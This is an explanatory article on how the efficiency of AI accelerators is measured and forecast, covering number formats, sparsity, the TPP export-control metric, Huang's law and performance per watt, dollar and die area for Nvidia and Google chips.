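# Measuring and forecasting the efficiency of AI chips across generations

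## What hardware efficiency means and why it is forecast

Hardware efficiency is the amount of computation a chip can perform per unit of a scarce resource, usually per dollar, per watt or per square millimetre of silicon. These ratios have generally risen from one design to the next for the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and forecasters extend the trend to estimate how much computing power AI developers will have. A chip can cost more and draw more power than its predecessor and still be more efficient. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) report in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the power rating of Nvidia's fastest data-centre chip rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025. The launch price rose too, but operations per second grew much faster than either price or power.

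### Accelerators and their generations

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for the parallel arithmetic used in neural networks. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which descend from chips for computer graphics, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI, the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025, about half of them Nvidia's.

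Most of an accelerator's work is matrix multiplication. A neural network stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers, called matrices, and running the network means multiplying these by other matrices that hold the data. To compute one entry of the product, the chip multiplies the numbers in a row of the first matrix by those in a column of the second, pair by pair, and adds up the results. Multiplying two n × n matrices this way takes n³ multiply-and-add steps, or 2n³ operations under the convention of counting the multiplication and the addition separately. No entry depends on any other, so a chip with enough arithmetic units can work on thousands of them at once. Nvidia's first Tensor Cores, specialised matrix units introduced with its Volta design in 2017, each took in 4 × 4 matrices and completed 4³ = 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle.

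A chip's peak performance, the most operations per second it can do according to its specification, follows from such counts. Google's TPU v2, also from 2017, has two grids of 128 × 128 multipliers and adders. Each grid performs 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 operations per tick. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) lists the chip's peak as 46 trillion operations per second, which implies a clock of about 0.7 billion ticks per second. This peak is an upper limit because it assumes that every multiplier is busy on every tick.

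Vendors release chip designs in generations, or families of products. Nvidia's recent generations are Volta (2017), Ampere (2020), Hopper (2022), Blackwell (2024) and Rubin, which had only recently begun to ship in autumn 2026, according to Epoch AI. Products within a generation can differ a great deal. Hopper includes both the H100, long the standard accelerator for training large models, and the H20, a reduced version for the Chinese market that Epoch AI counts as about 0.15 of an H100 in its sales data.

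### Where the gains come from

Factories make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon typically 300 millimetres across, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They then cut each wafer into rectangles called dies. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Newer nodes fit more transistors, the electronic switches from which chips are made, into each square millimetre. Each node is named after a length, such as 28 or 7 nanometres, which once described a physical feature of the transistor but is now mostly just a label.

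For decades, most of the improvement in computing came from smaller transistors. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip had been growing by about a factor of two per year, and projected a rise from 50 to 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, which is what people usually mean by Moore's law. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, described a related rule for power, now called Dennard scaling. If engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and voltage by a factor k, it switches k times faster on 1/k² of the power, and k² as many transistors fit into the same area. Power per square millimetre stays constant while computation per square millimetre rises, so each new generation of transistors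 improved performance per watt almost automatically. Dennard scaling failed because the voltage could not keep falling. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) explains that current leakage in very small transistors and the threshold voltage each needs to switch together set a minimum power per transistor. Hennessy and Patterson (2019), in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, date the slowdown of Dennard scaling to 2007 and its effective end to 2012. Moore's law has weakened more gradually, and they estimate that the gap between its prediction and actual chips was about 15-fold by 2018.

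Accelerators nevertheless improved quickly in the years that followed. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told a 2023 conference that the speed of a single Nvidia GPU at inference (running a trained model) had risen a thousandfold in ten years. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* names this trend after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Outlines Jensen 'Huang's Law' of Computing* reported from the same talk that shrinking transistors had contributed little. A later slide, published by the National Academies, extends the series to a 5,000-fold gain over twelve years, from 3.94 trillion operations per second on the K20X of 2012 to 20,000 trillion on the Blackwell-generation B200. The slide divides the gain among five sources, shown in the table below. Where it gives two figures for a source, the table uses the larger. Because the factors multiply, the last column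 gives each factor's share of the sum of their logarithms.

| Source of gain | Factor | Share of the gain (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller number formats | 32 | 41% |
| Complex instructions, including matrix units | 12.5 | 30% |
| Newer process nodes | 3 | 13% |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2 | 8% |
| Larger die area | 2 | 8% |
| Product | 4,800 | 100% |

These sources differ in kind. A number format with fewer bits needs smaller multipliers and moves less data. Halving the bits roughly doubles the throughput, but the 2012 chip and the 2024 chip are then no longer doing the same arithmetic. Epoch AI also judges that formats, now down to 8 or 4 bits, have little or no room left to shrink. With complex instructions, a single command starts a whole small matrix multiplication, so the chip spends less energy fetching and decoding commands for each unit of arithmetic. Extra die area raises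 performance per chip but does not by itself raise performance per square millimetre. The optical equipment that patterns wafers limits the size of a single die, so Nvidia's Blackwell and Google's Ironwood TPU each join two dies in one package. The slide's heading gives a 5,000-fold gain for performance and a 1,250-fold gain for efficiency. The remaining factor of four presumably reflects the newer chip's higher power.

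Google's figures can be broken down similarly, with fewer changes in the arithmetic. Between TPU v2 and TPU v5p (2023), peak 16-bit performance rose tenfold, from 46 to 459 trillion operations per second. The number of matrix units rose from two to eight, and the clock speed implied by the specifications rose by a factor of 2.5, which together account for the increase. Ironwood (2025) then raised the 16-bit peak fivefold, with larger matrix units and a second die. It also supports 8-bit numbers, which doubles the headline figure to 4,614 trillion operations per second.

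Memory has also improved, though less than arithmetic. Modern accelerators keep their data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the die. Faster memory reduces the time the matrix units spend idle waiting for data, but it doesn't raise peak performance. The TPU v2 could read 700 billion bytes per second, so it had to perform about 66 operations for each byte it read to keep its matrix units busy. The figure for Ironwood at 16 bits is 316, because arithmetic throughput grew fiftyfold while memory bandwidth grew only tenfold.

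### From efficiency to computing capacity

Forecasters care about efficiency because it converts a budget into a quantity of computing. They use two identities:

computing capacity = spending × price-performance

computing capacity = power × energy efficiency

Price-performance is performance per dollar, and energy efficiency is performance per watt. Both identities hold by definition, since the dollars or the watts cancel.

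Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent about $60.1 billion on AI accelerators in the last quarter of 2025. At $26,000 each, Epoch's figure for the price of an H100 that year, the money would have bought 2.31 million H100s. But most of it went to newer chips, and the average dollar bought 2.32 times as much performance as a dollar spent on H100s. The quarter's sales therefore came to about 2.31 million × 2.32 ≈ 5.4 million H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s with the same total performance as the chips sold.

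The second identity suits a developer with a fixed supply of electricity. If 100 megawatts are available for accelerators, excluding cooling and other equipment, the developer could run 250,000 of Nvidia's Ampere-generation A100s, which are rated at 400 watts each. Epoch AI's data counts each A100 as 0.315 of an H100, so these chips would provide about 79,000 H100-equivalents. The same supply could run only 143,000 of the newer H100s, at 700 watts each, but they would provide 1.8 times as much computing capacity.

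Which identity matters more depends on what is in short supply. Chips and the computing time to run them make up 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI found breakdowns, so price-performance directly affects how much computing those companies can afford. Jouppi and colleagues report that, now that electricity for new data centres is hard to obtain, designers watch performance per watt more than performance per dollar of total ownership cost.

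The identities also hold for growth factors. Between TPU v2 and Ironwood, the rated power of Google's largest TPU systems grew 123-fold and their performance per watt grew 29.3-fold, so their total peak performance grew about 3,600-fold (123 × 29.3). Performance growth is also commonly split into growth in the number of chips and growth in performance per chip. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that each had grown about 1.6-fold a year in the leading systems, so total performance had grown roughly 2.5-fold a year.

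Such splits help forecasters judge how long a trend can last. The computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, through more chips, longer training runs and better chips. Adding chips takes more money and electricity, and training runs cannot lengthen forever, so continued growth on a flat budget has to come from better chips.

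### Growth rates, slopes and doubling times

Studies express the pace of improvement in several ways, and comparing them requires a conversion. Suppose that efficiency grows at a constant proportional rate, so that after t years it equals its starting value times e^(βt). On a graph of the logarithm of efficiency against time this is a straight line, and β, the log slope, is its steepness. One year multiplies efficiency by e^β, so the annual growth rate is

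g = e^β − 1, or equivalently β = ln(1 + g).

Efficiency has doubled when e^(βt) = 2, which gives

doubling time = ln 2 / β ≈ 0.693 / β.

The table applies these formulas to three rates. Its last column uses the spending identity to give the factor by which annual spending must change for the capacity bought each year to grow tenfold in five years.

| Growth rate g | Log slope β | Doubling time | Gain in five years | Spending factor for tenfold capacity |
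|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.262 | 2.64 years | 3.7× | 2.7 |
| 49% | 0.399 | 1.74 years | 7.3× | 1.4 |
| 62% | 0.482 | 1.44 years | 11.2× | 0.9 |

If efficiency improves by 30% a year, buyers must nearly triple their spending to reach the goal, whereas at 62% they can reach it while cutting their spending by a tenth. A difference that looks modest as an annual percentage can therefore determine whether buyers can afford what a forecast assumes.

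The conversions can also reveal inconsistencies in published figures. In its overview, Epoch AI reports that leading chips become roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year and double in efficiency about every 2.7 years, but 40% a year means doubling every 2.06 years, and doubling every 2.7 years means 29% a year. Jouppi and colleagues equate their 3,600-fold gain over eight years with a compound rate of nearly 100% a year, but doubling every year for eight years gives only a 256-fold gain. The correct rate is 3,600^(1/8) − 1, or about 178% a year.

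### Why published rates disagree

Such errors explain little of the disagreement in the literature. Careful studies of the same industry reach very different rates of progress, even when they use many of the same specification sheets. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that some earlier analyses put the annual rate for 16-bit arithmetic 26 to 37 percentage points below their own estimate, while the trend known as Huang's law is nearly double their estimate.

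Five choices by the analyst account for most of the spread. The first is the unit of work, since an operation on 4-bit numbers is less work than one on 16-bit numbers. The second is the denominator, which may be dollars, watts or die area. The third is the sample, which might contain every chip that a vendor has released, only the fastest of each year, or the ones that customers bought in quantity. The fourth is the fitting method. A regression line follows the average chip, whereas other methods follow the frontier, the set of chips that no other chip or mixture of chips beats on every measure considered. The fifth is how to extrapolate, which requires deciding how many years the fitted rate will hold and whether gains from a source such as smaller number formats can happen again.

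## Counting work across number formats

Chip makers usually state performance in TFLOP/s, or trillions of floating-point operations per second. One operation is a single addition or multiplication, but the unit doesn't specify how precise the numbers are or which circuits do the arithmetic. This hardly mattered when everyone used the same format. *Back to Bits* (Hawkins and Vuduc, 2025) points out that for about forty years, people could assume a floating-point operation meant adding or multiplying 64-bit numbers in one standard format.

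That assumption no longer holds. According to Nvidia's *GTC Wrap-Up*, Jensen Huang presented a single rack of Blackwell chips at the company's 2024 developer conference as an "exaflop AI system" (an exaflop per second is a million TFLOP/s) and said that the world had only two or three exaflop machines. Those machines were supercomputers that had reached an exaflop in 64-bit arithmetic, while Nvidia rated its new systems on 4-bit arithmetic.

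### What a specification counts as an operation

A floating-point format is scientific notation in binary. One bit holds the sign, a few bits hold an exponent that sets the scale, and the rest hold the digits. FP64 gives about sixteen significant decimal digits, FP32 about seven and FP16 about three. FP8 has two common variants, one with four exponent bits and three digit bits and the other with five and two. FP4 has two exponent bits and one digit bit, so it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Software makes such a coarse format usable by storing an extra scaling factor for each small block of numbers, every 16 in Nvidia's NVFP4 and every 32 in the industry standard MXFP4.

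Narrow formats save a lot of silicon because the size of a circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of the number of digits in each. As in long multiplication on paper, the circuit has to multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other.

The type of circuit matters as much as the format. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, can do about 31 TFLOP/s of FP16 arithmetic on its general-purpose cores and 125 TFLOP/s on its Tensor Cores, which handle only matrix multiplication. Either number correctly describes the V100's FP16 speed, but Del Sozzo and colleagues note that adding them would be wrong.

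The higher figure comes from a multiplication. The V100 has 640 Tensor Cores, each of which completes 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock tick, and the clock runs at 1.53 billion ticks per second:

640 × 64 × 2 × 1.53 billion ≈ 125 trillion operations per second.

This clock speed is the boost clock, the highest that the chip reaches when power and temperature allow. Nvidia's documents use it for all peak figures, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, and Hopper chips have a separate boost clock for most Tensor Core formats. If a V100 could sustain only 1.3 billion ticks per second under load, its ceiling would be 106 TFLOP/s.

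Sparsity can double the figure again. Since the Ampere generation, Tensor Cores have been able to skip zeros, provided that at least two of every four consecutive values are zero. The chip then does half the multiplications in half the time, but Nvidia counts the skipped ones as if the chip had done them. Hawkins and Vuduc observe that supercomputing's High Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark, by contrast, counts only operations on non-zero numbers. Nvidia argues that developers can set weights to zero in the required pattern without making a model less accurate, but a model without that pattern gains nothing from the doubled rate.

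Together these choices give a single chip a wide range of official speeds. The table lists some of Nvidia's figures for the H100.

| Arithmetic | H100 peak (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|
| FP64, general cores | 34 |
| FP64, Tensor Cores | 67 |
| FP16, Tensor Cores, dense | 989 |
| FP16, Tensor Cores, sparse | 1,979 |
| FP8, Tensor Cores, dense | 1,979 |
| FP8, Tensor Cores, sparse | 3,958 |

The highest figure is 116 times the lowest. An analyst who compares an early chip's figure from the top of such a list with a later chip's figure from the bottom will see very rapid progress, partly because the number format changed.

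### Four ways to compare chips

The most direct way to compare chips that support different number formats is to compare their performance in one format, ignoring sparsity. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) found that 16-bit performance had grown by 36% a year across AI accelerators, with a similar trend at 32 bits. Matrix units and specialised number formats brought gains beyond that rate.

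A chip does better on this measure if it has more or faster arithmetic units for the chosen format, so the measure becomes misleading when designers lose interest in that format. The FP64 performance of Nvidia's fastest data-centre chips peaked with the H100 in 2022 and then fell, because AI developers had little use for it. A forecast based on FP64 would wrongly show AI chips getting worse. Some older chips also lack hardware for the chosen format. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs had none for FP16 before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use the FP32 rate for earlier models.

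The arithmetic can change even when the label stays the same. The "32-bit" mode of Nvidia's Tensor Cores, TF32, keeps the range of FP32 but rounds its inputs to ten mantissa bits, the same number as FP16. A data series that switches from FP32 on general cores to TF32 on Tensor Cores therefore loses precision at the switch.

An analyst can instead rate each chip at the narrowest format its matrix units support. This is close to how vendors advertise, and it tracks the speed available to developers who adopt each new format as it arrives. But the series jumps whenever a vendor adds a format, even if no important model can use it yet. The operations counted at the end of the series are also much less precise than those at the start.

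**Multiplying by bit length.** US export rules give each operation a weight equal to its width. The definition is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

Total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 counts each step as two operations, so for AI chips TPP is TFLOP/s times bits. The bit length is that of the widest input to the multiplication. If a chip supports several formats, the rule uses the one with the highest TPP, and it excludes sparse figures. A chip meets the rule's main threshold of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. Nvidia's A100, at 312 TFLOP/s in dense FP16, has a TPP of 4,992.

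In 1991 American officials adopted an earlier measure, Composite Theoretical Performance, which adjusted for bit width with a non-linear formula. By 2006 an interagency group had concluded that this measure, which counted operations on short numbers, failed to distinguish cheap commodity computers from the vector supercomputers that mattered more to national security, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). Its replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance, as the Bureau of Industry and Security defines it, counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more. It therefore excludes an AI chip's FP16, FP8 and FP4 arithmetic.

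The 2022 rules again weighted performance by bit width. At first they used the larger of the input and output widths, but the government soon changed this to the input width alone, as Hawkins and Vuduc recount. Counting the output width would double an AI chip's score when its Tensor Cores multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the products in 32 bits. The regulations, as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026, still use TPP and require applicants for AI chip export licences to state the total TPP of each item.

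TPP is useful to forecasters because it removes most of the effect of number format. Halving the bits usually doubles the throughput, so TPP, the product of the two, stays the same. The H100 scores about 15,800 in both FP16 (989 × 16) and FP8 (1,979 × 8). Nvidia's 2025 B300 is an exception. Del Sozzo and colleagues list it at 4,500 TFLOP/s in FP8 and 14,000 in FP4, 3.1 times as much. Its TPP is therefore 36,000 at 8 bits but 56,000 at 4 bits, and the legal definition uses the higher value.

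TPP is also biased. If a model works equally well in FP16 and FP8, switching to FP8 doubles the useful work per second but leaves TPP unchanged. TPP's linear weighting by bit width also has no firm basis in engineering, since a multiplier's silicon area grows faster than its bit width. Because TPP counts only the highest-scoring format, a chip's 64-bit performance rarely affects its score. For example, the H100's FP64 Tensor Core rate would give it a TPP of only 4,288.

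H100-equivalents are easy to picture and to add up across different products, but the conversion depends on the number format. Epoch AI's factor of 0.315 for the A100 matches the ratio of the two chips' dense FP16 rates (312 / 989). The ratio at 8 bits is the same if the A100's 8-bit integer arithmetic is treated as equivalent to the H100's FP8. Comparing each chip's lowest-precision floating-point format instead halves the factor to about 0.16 (312 / 1,979).

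The ambiguity is greater for newer chips because they have an FP4 mode and the H100 does not. The next table shows three of the measures for three Nvidia chips, using dense figures. The last column shows the B300's score divided by the H100's.

| Measure | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) | B300 (2025) | H100-equivalents per B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (TFLOP/s) | 989 | 2,250 | 2,250 | 2.3 |
| Lowest format (TFLOP/s) | 1,979 | 9,000 | 14,000 | 7.1 |
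| TPP | 15,800 | 36,000 | 56,000 | 3.5 |

A company with 100,000 B300s thus owns about 230,000, 710,000 or 350,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the conversion. Arithmetic performance from the B200 to the B300 likewise either did not improve or improved by 56%. None of these conversions accounts for memory, which also differs between the chips.

### Huang's law without the format changes

Huang's law, the claim that the speed of a single Nvidia GPU has grown a thousandfold, depends heavily on the unit of work. One common version compares the P100 from 2016, at 19 TFLOP/s in FP16, with a Blackwell GPU from 2024, at 20,000 TFLOP/s in sparse FP4, a gain of 1,053 times in eight years.

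The two figures describe different kinds of operation, but the conversion takes only two steps. Without sparsity, the Blackwell chip does 10,000 TFLOP/s in FP4. Moving from 4 bits to 16 divides this by four, which leaves 2,500 TFLOP/s in dense FP16. The gain therefore splits as follows:

1,053 ≈ 132 (dense FP16) × 4 (smaller formats) × 2 (sparsity).

The next table converts these gains into annual rates.

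| End point in 2024 | Gain since 2016 | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse FP4 | 1,053× | 139% |
| Dense FP4 | 526× | 119% |
| Dense FP16 | 132× | 84% |

Nvidia also sells slower versions of the chip. Using the 2,250 TFLOP/s version from the earlier table would reduce the FP16 gain to 118 times and the annual rate to 82%.

Even the 84% rate includes a one-time gain from the introduction of matrix units. The P100 had none, and the V100 added them a year later, raising the FP16 peak from 19 to 125 TFLOP/s. From the V100 to 2024, the peak rose 20-fold in seven years, or 53% a year. Matrix units have kept improving since the V100, so removing their whole contribution from the trend would be wrong. But forecasting growth of 84% a year means assuming that a gain as large as the one from the first matrix units will recur every eight years.

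Nvidia's own estimate of the gain from number formats is higher. Nvidia reports that Dally, in his 2023 talk, attributed a factor of 16 of the thousandfold gain to simpler numbers. That series runs from an older chip with 32-bit arithmetic to one with 8-bit arithmetic, so the number of bits alone would suggest a factor of 4. The factor is presumably larger because narrow multipliers take up less silicon, which leaves room for additional units. In the split into 132, 4 and 2, those units count as ordinary progress whenever they also raise the FP16 rate.

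### How far formats can shrink

Del Sozzo and colleagues object to Huang's law because it mixes formats of different capability and because they find it implausible that bit widths will keep shrinking. Between 2016 and 2024 the headline format went from 16 bits to 4. Another eight years at that pace would bring it to 1 bit, the minimum, in 2032. Extending the 139% rate to 2032 assumes that AI developers will be multiplying single bits by then, and that a further form of sparsity will double the count again.

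People usually defend these gains as real because low precision is useful, and there is good evidence that it is. Hopper chips already run models in a changing mixture of 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. In 2025 Nvidia researchers trained a language model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (word fragments), mostly in NVFP4 but with some sensitive layers in higher precision. Its accuracy nearly matched that of the same model trained in FP8. For inference, OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 with most of their weights in MXFP4, which lets the larger one, with about 117 billion parameters, fit in the memory of a single 80-gigabyte GPU.

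But such results don't always justify using the peak FP4 rate. If software stores weights in 4 bits but multiplies them by 16-bit data, it saves memory while the arithmetic runs at 16-bit speed. A model with some layers in higher precision also gets less than the full speedup. If 15% of its operations stay in FP16 and the rest run four times as fast in FP4, the total time falls to 0.15 + 0.85 / 4 ≈ 0.36 of the original, a speedup of 2.8.

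Developers who moved from FP16 to FP4 did get more useful computation from each chip, so the reply is correct about past gains, and an account of them should include this one. It is much more doubtful that the same thing can happen again. According to NVIDIA, Dally sees further opportunities in how chips represent numbers, but only two halvings remain, from four bits to one. If throughput only doubles with each halving, they could add at most a factor of four. It seems safer to treat format gains as a limited total than as part of an annual growth rate.

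Chips appear to improve faster when each is rated at its lowest supported number format than when all are rated in FP16. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) projects the cost of computation to find when generating an AI image again becomes cheaper than keeping it on disk. It estimates energy per operation by dividing the rated power of data-centre GPUs by their dense throughput. In FP16, the energy per trillion operations fell from 14.14 joules for the P100 in 2016 to 1.28 for the A100 in 2020 and 0.44 for the B200 in 2024, and the fitted trend is a decline of about 31% a year. With each chip at its lowest supported format, the decline is about 42% a year. Hardware cost per TFLOP/s fell by 30% a year in FP16 and 41% at the lowest format.

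These are rates of decline, and they look closer together than they are. If energy per operation falls by 31%, operations per joule rise by 1 / 0.69 − 1 = 45%. A 42% decline means a rise of 72%. Over eight years the difference compounds to

(0.69 / 0.58)^8 ≈ 4,

which is the factor that one would expect from moving from 16 bits to 4. The format effect explains the whole gap between the two trends. Zheng and colleagues use the FP16 price trend in their projections to 2045, as the more conservative choice. For a twenty-year horizon it is hard to defend the other one.

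### Measuring computation as information

Hawkins and Vuduc propose measuring computational work in a unit that would not depend on number format, instead of in operations. They borrow the unit from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which measures a channel by how much its output reveals about its input. By this measure, a circuit that always returns zero does no work, however many operations per second it performs, because its output reveals nothing about its input.

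The basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about a value before one sees it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of each possible value x. If an 8-bit number is equally likely to take any of its 256 values, its entropy is 8 bits. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about the input X that comes from knowing the output Y:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

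The capacity of a circuit is the largest mutual information that any distribution of inputs can produce. Multiplying it by the number of operations per second gives a speed in bits per second.

Capacity is hard to calculate exactly, so Hawkins and Vuduc suggest approximating it as the total width of the inputs or the total width of the outputs, whichever is smaller. Multiplying two 8-bit integers and keeping a 16-bit result scores 16 bits. Comparing two 64-bit numbers scores 1 bit, because the answer is yes or no. The approximation is an upper limit, because the result of an operation may not fully reveal its inputs. For example, 3 × 4 and 2 × 6 give the same product.

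For a multiplication with a wide enough output, this is nearly the same as TPP. One multiply-and-add step on b-bit numbers contributes 2b to TPP, which is also the combined width of the two numbers being multiplied. The proposal therefore gives a theoretical reason for the bit-width weight that regulators had adopted as a practical fix. It also gives a reason to exclude sparse figures, since a value known in advance to be zero has no entropy.

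The measure also accounts for random errors and wasted bit patterns, which TPP cannot. Random errors reduce mutual information, so a noisy chip would score lower than an exact one with the same number of operations. This could matter for analog hardware, though the detailed treatment so far covers only exact digital circuits. Wasted bit patterns also lower a format's score. FP16 reserves many of them for "not a number", the result of an invalid calculation, so it captures only 97.85% of the information that 16 bits could hold. The correction is about this small for most formats in use and would barely alter a growth rate.

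It is harder to decide what counts as one operation. The V100's Tensor Core multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of 16-bit numbers in each clock tick. This takes 64 multiplications with 32 bits of input each, or 2,048 bits in total. But the two matrices contain only 32 numbers, or 512 bits, and the result, sixteen 32-bit numbers, is also 512 bits. Counting the matrix product as a single operation therefore gives a quarter of the total, because each input number is used in four multiplications. For n × n matrices, the two counts of input bits differ by a factor of n. Hawkins and Vuduc add up the capacities of parallel circuits only if the circuits are independent, and the multiplications within a matrix product are not. Counting the multiplications separately gives something close to TPP, while counting whole matrix products would remove much of the gain from larger matrix units.

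## Dividing performance by watts, dollars and die area

After choosing a unit of work, an analyst has to choose the resource to divide it by. The table gives the necessary figures for five generations of Nvidia's data-centre chips, with all performance in dense FP16.

| Chip | Year | Dense FP16 (TFLOP/s) | Power rating (W) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Die area (mm²) | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
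| P100 | 2016 | 21.2 | 300 | 732 | 610 | $5,700 |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 300 | 900 | 815 | – |
| A100 (80 GB) | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 2,039 | 826 | $12,000 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 700 | 3,350 | 814 | $30,000 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 1,628 (assumed) | $37,000 |

The speeds, power ratings and bandwidths for the first three chips come from data sheets by NVIDIA (2016), NVIDIA (2019) and NVIDIA (2021), and those for the H100 come from NVIDIA's product page. For the B200, NVIDIA lists 36,000 TFLOP/s with sparsity for a board of eight, which works out to 2,250 TFLOP/s per chip in dense arithmetic. All these figures are for SXM modules, which mount directly on a server's GPU board. NVIDIA also sells most of these designs as PCIe cards for standard slots, usually with lower power limits. The 19 TFLOP/s often given for the P100 is for its PCIe card.

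Die areas for the P100 and V100 come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers*, and those for the A100 and H100 come from NVIDIA (2022). The B200's area is based on the assumption that each of its two dies is as large as the H100's.

Even official figures differ between documents. NVIDIA's first V100 data sheet, from 2017, listed 120 TFLOP/s instead of 125. The H100's announced memory bandwidth was 3,000 GB/s, 10% below the final value. For the B200, NVIDIA (2026) lists 64 TB/s for an eight-chip server, or 8,000 GB/s per chip, but its data sheet for the eight-chip board gives up to 62 TB/s. Discrepancies of this size barely affect a growth rate measured over eight years. The choice of denominator has a much larger effect, as the gains from one generation to the next show.

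| Step | Performance | Per watt | Per dollar | Per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 to V100 | 5.9× | 5.9× | – | 4.4× |
| V100 to A100 | 2.5× | 1.9× | – | 2.5× |
| A100 to H100 | 3.2× | 1.8× | 1.3× | 3.2× |
| H100 to B200 | 2.3× | 1.6× | 2.0× | 1.1× |

Performance per unit of die area rose sharply with the H100 and hardly at all with the B200. Performance per dollar rose more with the B200 than with the H100. Performance per watt rose by similar amounts with both chips, slightly less than it had with the A100. An analyst who had only the last three chips could honestly report that progress was speeding up or that it had nearly stopped, depending on the measure.

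Gains in performance per watt also depend on which measure of performance is used. Memory bandwidth per watt fell by 6%, from 5.1 GB/s on the A100 to 4.8 GB/s on the H100, before rising to 8.0 GB/s on the B200. On paper, the H100 was therefore no more energy-efficient than the A100 for workloads limited by memory bandwidth.

### What a power rating measures

The power rating in the table is the thermal design power (TDP), the sustained power that a chip's cooling is designed for. Engineers need it to plan cooling and power supplies. It is neither the highest power a chip can draw nor the average. TDP is often about two-thirds of peak draw, according to a computer architecture textbook cited by Del Sozzo and colleagues. A chip waiting for data can draw much less than its TDP. The labels also vary. Nvidia's sheets for the P100 and V100 list "max power consumption" instead of TDP.

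Using TDP in place of actual power distorts the efficiency growth rate only if the ratio between the two changes over time. If every chip drew 80% of its TDP on average, dividing by TDP would understate each chip's efficiency by the same proportion, and the error would cancel when comparing any two chips.

A more serious difficulty is that TDP is partly a setting. Nvidia describes the H100's as "up to 700W (configurable)". The power that a switching circuit uses is roughly proportional to

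V² × f,

where V is the voltage and f the clock frequency. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage. If the voltage has to rise in proportion to the frequency, power grows with the cube of speed, and a chip that runs at 80% of its full speed needs only 0.8³ ≈ 51% of the power. The V100 had a mode that came close to this rule. According to its data sheet, it provided up to 80% of the performance at half the power, which makes the same chip 1.6 times as efficient.

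Nvidia sells the Blackwell design at several power levels. The table combines the B200 figures above with figures for the B100 from Exxact, a hardware reseller, and figures for the version in GB200 systems from Lockwood's online notes.

| Version | Dense FP16 (TFLOP/s) | TDP (W) | TFLOP/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| B100 | 1,800 | 700 | 2.57 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 1,000 | 2.25 |
| GB200 version | 2,500 | 1,200 | 2.08 |

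Going from 1,000 to 1,200 watts adds 250 TFLOP/s, or 1.25 TFLOP/s per extra watt, which is little more than half of the B200's average per watt. Nvidia therefore used part of the new design's efficiency to make each chip faster. Blackwell does 1.8 times as much work per watt as the H100 when both run at 700 watts, compared with 1.6 times when Blackwell runs at 1,000 watts. The comparison at equal power better measures how much the technology improved.

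The rated efficiency of PCIe cards can be misleadingly high. The A100 has the same official peak of 312 TFLOP/s as a 400-watt module and as a 250-watt card, which gives 0.78 TFLOP/s per watt for the module and 1.25 for the card. But the peak assumes the boost clock. Tom's Hardware warned when the A100 launched that it might not maintain that clock under heavy load, and the 250-watt card is even less likely to. The H100 NVL, a later PCIe card, has a dense peak of about 835 TFLOP/s at a configurable 350 to 400 watts. That works out at 2.1 to 2.4 TFLOP/s per watt, about the same as the B200. Efficiency therefore appears to rise almost threefold in one generation from an A100 module to an H100 NVL, with no further gain from the H100 NVL to the B200.

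### From the chip to the data centre

A chip depends on other hardware that also draws power. Exxact lists 2,700 watts for the whole GB200 module, which joins two Blackwell GPUs to a central processor. The GPUs account for 2,400 watts of this, so including the processor lowers efficiency from 2.08 to 1.85 TFLOP/s per watt. Network switches, storage, power conversion and cooling use more power. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200*, a page by a semiconductor research firm, puts the chip's all-in draw at roughly 1.7 kilowatts, compared with a TDP of 1 kilowatt.

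The conversion is a division:

performance per all-in watt = performance per TDP watt / all-in watts per TDP watt.

For the B200 this gives 2.25 / 1.7 ≈ 1.3 TFLOP/s per watt. A site with 100 megawatts in total could power about 59,000 B200s, whereas dividing by TDP alone would give 100,000.

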